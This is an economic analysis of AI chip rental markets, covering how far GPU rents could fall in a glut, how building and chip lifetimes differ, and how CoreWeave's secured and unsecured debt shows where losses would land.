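Rents can fall by a third even in a year when demand doubles. SemiAnalysis described demand in spring 2026 as relatively inelastic, meaning that tenants hardly cut back when prices rose. This helps to explain why rents rose sharply, but inelastic demand also makes rents fall faster once supply overtakes demand. The market where owners had the best evidence of rising rents was therefore also the one most exposed to a fall.

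In a glut, rents can fall as low as the cost of keeping the chip running. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compared the risk to the glut of fibre-optic cable around 2000, when telecommunications companies laid more than customers needed and prices collapsed. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* adds that current rents do not indicate a glut, since H100 rents had risen 45% since December.

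The fall would also depend on which uses weakened. If developers found that larger training runs no longer improved their models, they could move the chips to inference, where the chips would keep most of their value. If customers stopped paying for AI, inference income would fall, and so would training budgets, because investors fund training expecting that income. Recommender systems and scientific simulation would continue, but they use too small a share of the chips to absorb the rest.

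Burry draws a parallel with the computer-leasing business of the late 1960s. Leasing companies bought IBM mainframes, assumed they would last eight years when IBM assumed four, and charged lower rents than IBM. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM released the System/370, and the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80% by 1970. AI chips have kept their rental value better so far, since rents for H100s rose after two newer generations reached the market. But chips may be much less scarce in a few years than they are in 2026.

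### Buildings and power connections

The building and the chips in a data centre have very different lifetimes. Zuckerberg put the cost of capacity at roughly $15 billion a gigawatt. That is the top of CoinShares' range for AI infrastructure, and it probably leaves out the chips. The next table adds 478,000 Blackwells, as many as a gigawatt can run, at an assumed $40,000 each. The 20-year building life is also an assumption.

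| Asset, per gigawatt | Cost | Life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, cooling and backup power | $15 billion | 20 years | $0.75 billion |
| Chips, if they last six years | $19 billion | 6 years | $3.2 billion |
| Chips, if they last three years | $19 billion | 3 years | $6.4 billion |

Chips make up a little over half of the initial cost but 81% to 90% of the yearly cost. A long-lived building therefore protects only a small part of an investor's yearly cost, although it could keep a good part of its value after the first chips have lost theirs.

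Buildings can also go out of date. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities* reports that the power and cooling that chips need can change greatly within 12 to 18 months, while leases run for 13 to 20 years. It quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying he did not want to get stuck with huge capacity for a single generation of chips. The grid connection is the most adaptable part of a data centre, since any large user of electricity can take it over.

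One such user is a bitcoin miner, but as with Pearl, each megawatt-hour earns less as more capacity switches to mining. In September 2026 the newest mining machines brought in $179 per megawatt-hour. If 3 gigawatts of AI sites, a tenth of the capacity at the end of 2025, switched to those machines, they would add a third to Bitcoin's computing power and cut that revenue to about $134. If all 30 gigawatts switched, revenue would fall to about $41 per megawatt-hour, or $53 if every existing miner stopped mining. Electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would use up all or nearly all of that revenue, leaving little or nothing to pay for the machines.

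Feeley points out that canals, railways and fibre networks outlasted the manias that paid for them, even though many of the first investors lost money. Power connections and halls would likewise be useful to whoever bought them cheaply from a bankrupt owner, and a crash could leave the world with more usable computing capacity than it would otherwise have had. This does little to reassure a company deciding whether to build, because the remaining value would go to the later buyer.

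### Who takes the loss

Contracts determine who loses money if a chip turns out to be worth less than expected. At the start of December 2026, CoreWeave was borrowing $4.3 billion to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, that it operates with Core Scientific, and Meta had contracted to use the chips, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. If chip rents fall during the contract, Meta overpays and CoreWeave's income stays the same. If they fall after it ends, CoreWeave has old chips and a lower income, but it will have gradually paid down the six-year loan. If CoreWeave fails, the lenders have a claim on the chips and on Meta's payments, and the holders of its ordinary bonds share what remains.

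Lenders charge CoreWeave very different rates for these risks, depending on the debt. It initially offered 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on the Meta-backed loan, then cut the margin to about 3 points as orders exceeded $10 billion. On 4 December, the day after the deadline for orders, its unsecured bonds due in 2031 yielded close to 18%, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, on the German finance site Aktiencheck. Bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were already yielding 15% by mid-October, CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* reported. The chips behind the Meta loan are the same kind that CoreWeave buys for other customers, so most of the difference probably comes from Meta's promise to pay and the lenders' first claim on the assets. The 18% yield also suggests that investors don't trust the resale value of the many chips CoreWeave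 owns.

An owner's interest rate affects the rent it needs to charge. At the beginning of December, an Amazon bond due in 2031 yielded 5.5% and CoreWeave's yielded 16.2%. On a $40,000 chip financed entirely at those rates, the difference is about $4,300 a year, or $0.49 an hour, which exceeds the cost of the chip's space and electricity. CoreWeave avoids most of this extra interest by borrowing against chips and contracts, and it expects its next secured loan to cover more than 90% of the investment. But pledging more assets leaves less for the holders of its unsecured bonds.

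*CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026), which summarises a Reuters analysis, puts the premium on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds over safe benchmarks at 557 basis points (5.57 percentage points), against 18 for large cloud companies. The figure must be the increase over three months, because CoreWeave's 17.5% yield is more than 12 points above that of American government bonds. If so, investors became far more wary of CoreWeave in the autumn but hardly changed their view of the richest companies. The premium for Oracle, which also borrows heavily, rose by 178 basis points.

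CoreWeave's revenue grew 168% in a year to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company raised its forecast, so weak demand was not the cause (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). But Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* reported that CoreWeave carried at least $35 billion of debt in October, and that the research firm CreditSights expected it to spend about $80 billion more than it took in over the next three and a half years. Its customers add to the risk. CoreWeave has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $22 billion, and its bonds fell on 4 December after a report that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its internal target.

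The largest companies have made far bigger commitments and have more income to meet them. Burry estimates that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle have signed nearly $1.2 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and more than $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments. With guarantees and other obligations, he puts the total above $3 trillion. Few of these sums appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. If demand fell, the companies would still have to pay for buildings they did not need, while landlords and chip makers would keep their income until the contracts ended.

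Companies would record such losses late. Under American rules, a company writes down equipment only when the total undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment falls below book value. Rajgopal notes that companies usually run this test on groups of assets, so good contracts can hide bad ones. Companies do not depreciate chips stored in a warehouse, although Burry argues that the chips lose value there.

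### More building, and less

Flexible assets justify more building than specialised ones, but if owners all count on the same fallback, they will build too much. If the buyers in the $40,000 example expect the fallback to be worth $20,000 but get $5,000 because they all turn to it at once, they needed a 64% chance of strong demand to break even, not 50%. Buyers who put the chance between 50% and 64% made a bad investment from the start. Heavy spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies are confident about demand, since some of it may rest on overvalued fallbacks.

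Better ways to insure against a fall in chips' value would also raise investment. Belt and Thomas, of Boston Consulting Group, estimate that if lenders could hedge the future value and rents of chips, data-centre companies would save $116 billion in interest on $3.6 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. Spending all of the savings on building would raise capacity by about 3%. The first such contracts are recent. Futures on rents for H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s began trading in the European Union on 3 December 2026, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), a press release, and American regulators were still reviewing similar ones. A future moves the loss from the chip's owner to the other party, so it can make each builder safer without reducing the total loss in a glut.

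Moving capacity to where it is needed reduces the need for new data centres, because existing chips meet some of the demand. Belt and Thomas cite an estimate that some companies use as little as 5% of the capacity of clusters they own or rent. Raising the use of a million H100s from 5% to 50% would add as much computing as 900,000 new H100s running at 50%, which would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power. Nobody has counted how many chips sit idle like this. Their owners keep them partly because they fear being unable to rent any later, so a market for reselling unused hours would reduce that fear and the chip orders it causes.

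Neither effect can change much in 2027, because companies had committed to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before it was built. Ko reported that Nebius, another chip-rental company, expects to sell all of its 2027 capacity. After 2027, borrowing matters more. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, another Aktiencheck article, reports that J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects the largest cloud companies to invest about $5.5 trillion in AI by 2030 and to fund only about a quarter of it from cash flow and new shares. If lenders pulled back only from the weakest borrowers, Amazon or Microsoft could take over some of the sites and chip orders, and total compute would change less than who owns it. If lenders also pulled back from the largest cloud companies, the industry would have to shrink its plans.

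Even then, chips already installed would keep running as long as the rent exceeded the cost of power. A slump would therefore lower rents and bond prices within weeks, new orders within months, and the amount of running compute much later. It would also distort estimates of compute based on spending. If rents fell 40% and a forecaster still divided a developer's cloud bill by the old price, the estimate would be 40% too low.
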